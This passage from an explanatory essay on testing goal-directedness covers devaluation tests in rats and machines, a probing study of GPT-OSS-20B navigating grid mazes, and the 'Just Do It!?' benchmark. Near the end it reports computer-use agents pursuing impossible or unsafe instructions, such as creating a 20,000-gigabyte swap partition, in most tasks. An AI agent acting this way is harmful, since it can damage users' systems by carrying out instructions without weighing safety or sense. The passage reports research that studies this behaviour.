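Storing values also saves time. The model-free dimmer only looks up a number, whereas a calculation takes more steps when there are more outcomes to consider. A machine that must act quickly in familiar conditions may do better with stored values, and the same may be true of an animal that relies on habits.

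### Passing with a longer list

The model-free dimmer failed the devaluation test because it had a single entry for bright rooms. With a camera, it could have one entry for "bright, somebody there" and another for "bright, nobody there". After enough sunny weekends with the room empty, the second entry would be close to zero. When the person left for good, the dimmer would stop at once and pass the test, although it would still predict nothing.

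Passing therefore shows only that the machine can cope with the change the tester chose. Passing is better evidence of a goal if the builder could not have listed the change and the machine did not meet it in training. For example, the person might stay at the desk but swap the screen for a paper book, or put on dark glasses. The tests should also differ in kind because, as Bennett argued, a goal has to cover cases that no single mechanism covers.

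The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment do well by this standard. Evolution can't have given rats a rule about pressing levers, though it may have given them one against eating food that once made them ill. The rats had also never worked for a food they had learned to dislike, so it is hard to see where a ready-made entry for this case could have come from.

After the builder has finished a machine, a tester could write down a large pool of changes and draw some at random. A machine that can handle 80% of the pool has only about a 1% chance of handling all 20 changes in a random draw. The builder can't prepare for the particular tests, though the pool still contains only changes that somebody thought of.

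### Tests on language models

Early measures of goal-directedness in artificial agents, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, relied on behaviour alone. An agent can score badly on such a measure because it is incompetent, however hard it tries. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this by accounting for what a language model is able to do. If a model can do each part of a task separately but fails at the whole, its failure suggests a lack of effort toward the goal, whereas a model that can't do the parts may be trying its best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's group found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

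Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small 2025 model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid with walls and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to full mazes. On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which rules out a simple preference for one direction.

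In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went toward it. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs.

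This resembles outcome devaluation, since a key without a door has lost its value. But the model had not practised fetching keys in these grids, so any habit must have come from elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues suspect it came from training, where keys often go with progress in games. Collecting a key that lies on a shortest route adds no steps, so the 67% may be a harmless preference. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance. Its wrong moves toward the key when there was no door are better evidence of a habit, because they took it off the shortest route.

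The researchers also trained a small separate network, a *probe*, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70% of the time and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls. Its predictions formed a rough map of how the model might represent the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on this decoded map, so those moves may have been sensible attempts based on a mistaken picture of the grid.

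That percentage should be read with caution because two of the four possible moves often bring one closer to a goal, so even a random move would often be right on the decoded map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, about 87% against 82.5%. After the model had reasoned about its next move, another probe predicted that move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It predicted five moves in a row only 7% of the time, though chance would give 0.1%. The model's activity thus contains some information about later moves, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses it to choose. Altering the activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered it in every layer at once.

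Another group of tests uses "goal-directed" in almost the opposite sense from the animal psychologists. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures how often agents that operate a computer pursue an instruction regardless of whether it is possible, safe or sensible. One task asks for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk that a computer uses as extra memory. On average, the agents showed this "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of the tasks. The lowest rates were 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63.3% for Claude Opus 4, and these two carried the task through in fewer than 40% of cases. A rat that kept working for a result it no longer had reason to want would fail the desire criterion. The agents may fail it too, unless what they want is to carry out the instruction.

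Finding a change that is new to the subject is also harder with a language model than with a rat. Experimenters can raise a rat from birth and know every lever it has pressed, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, which may well include stories about useless keys, impossible requests and people who went home and left the lights on.
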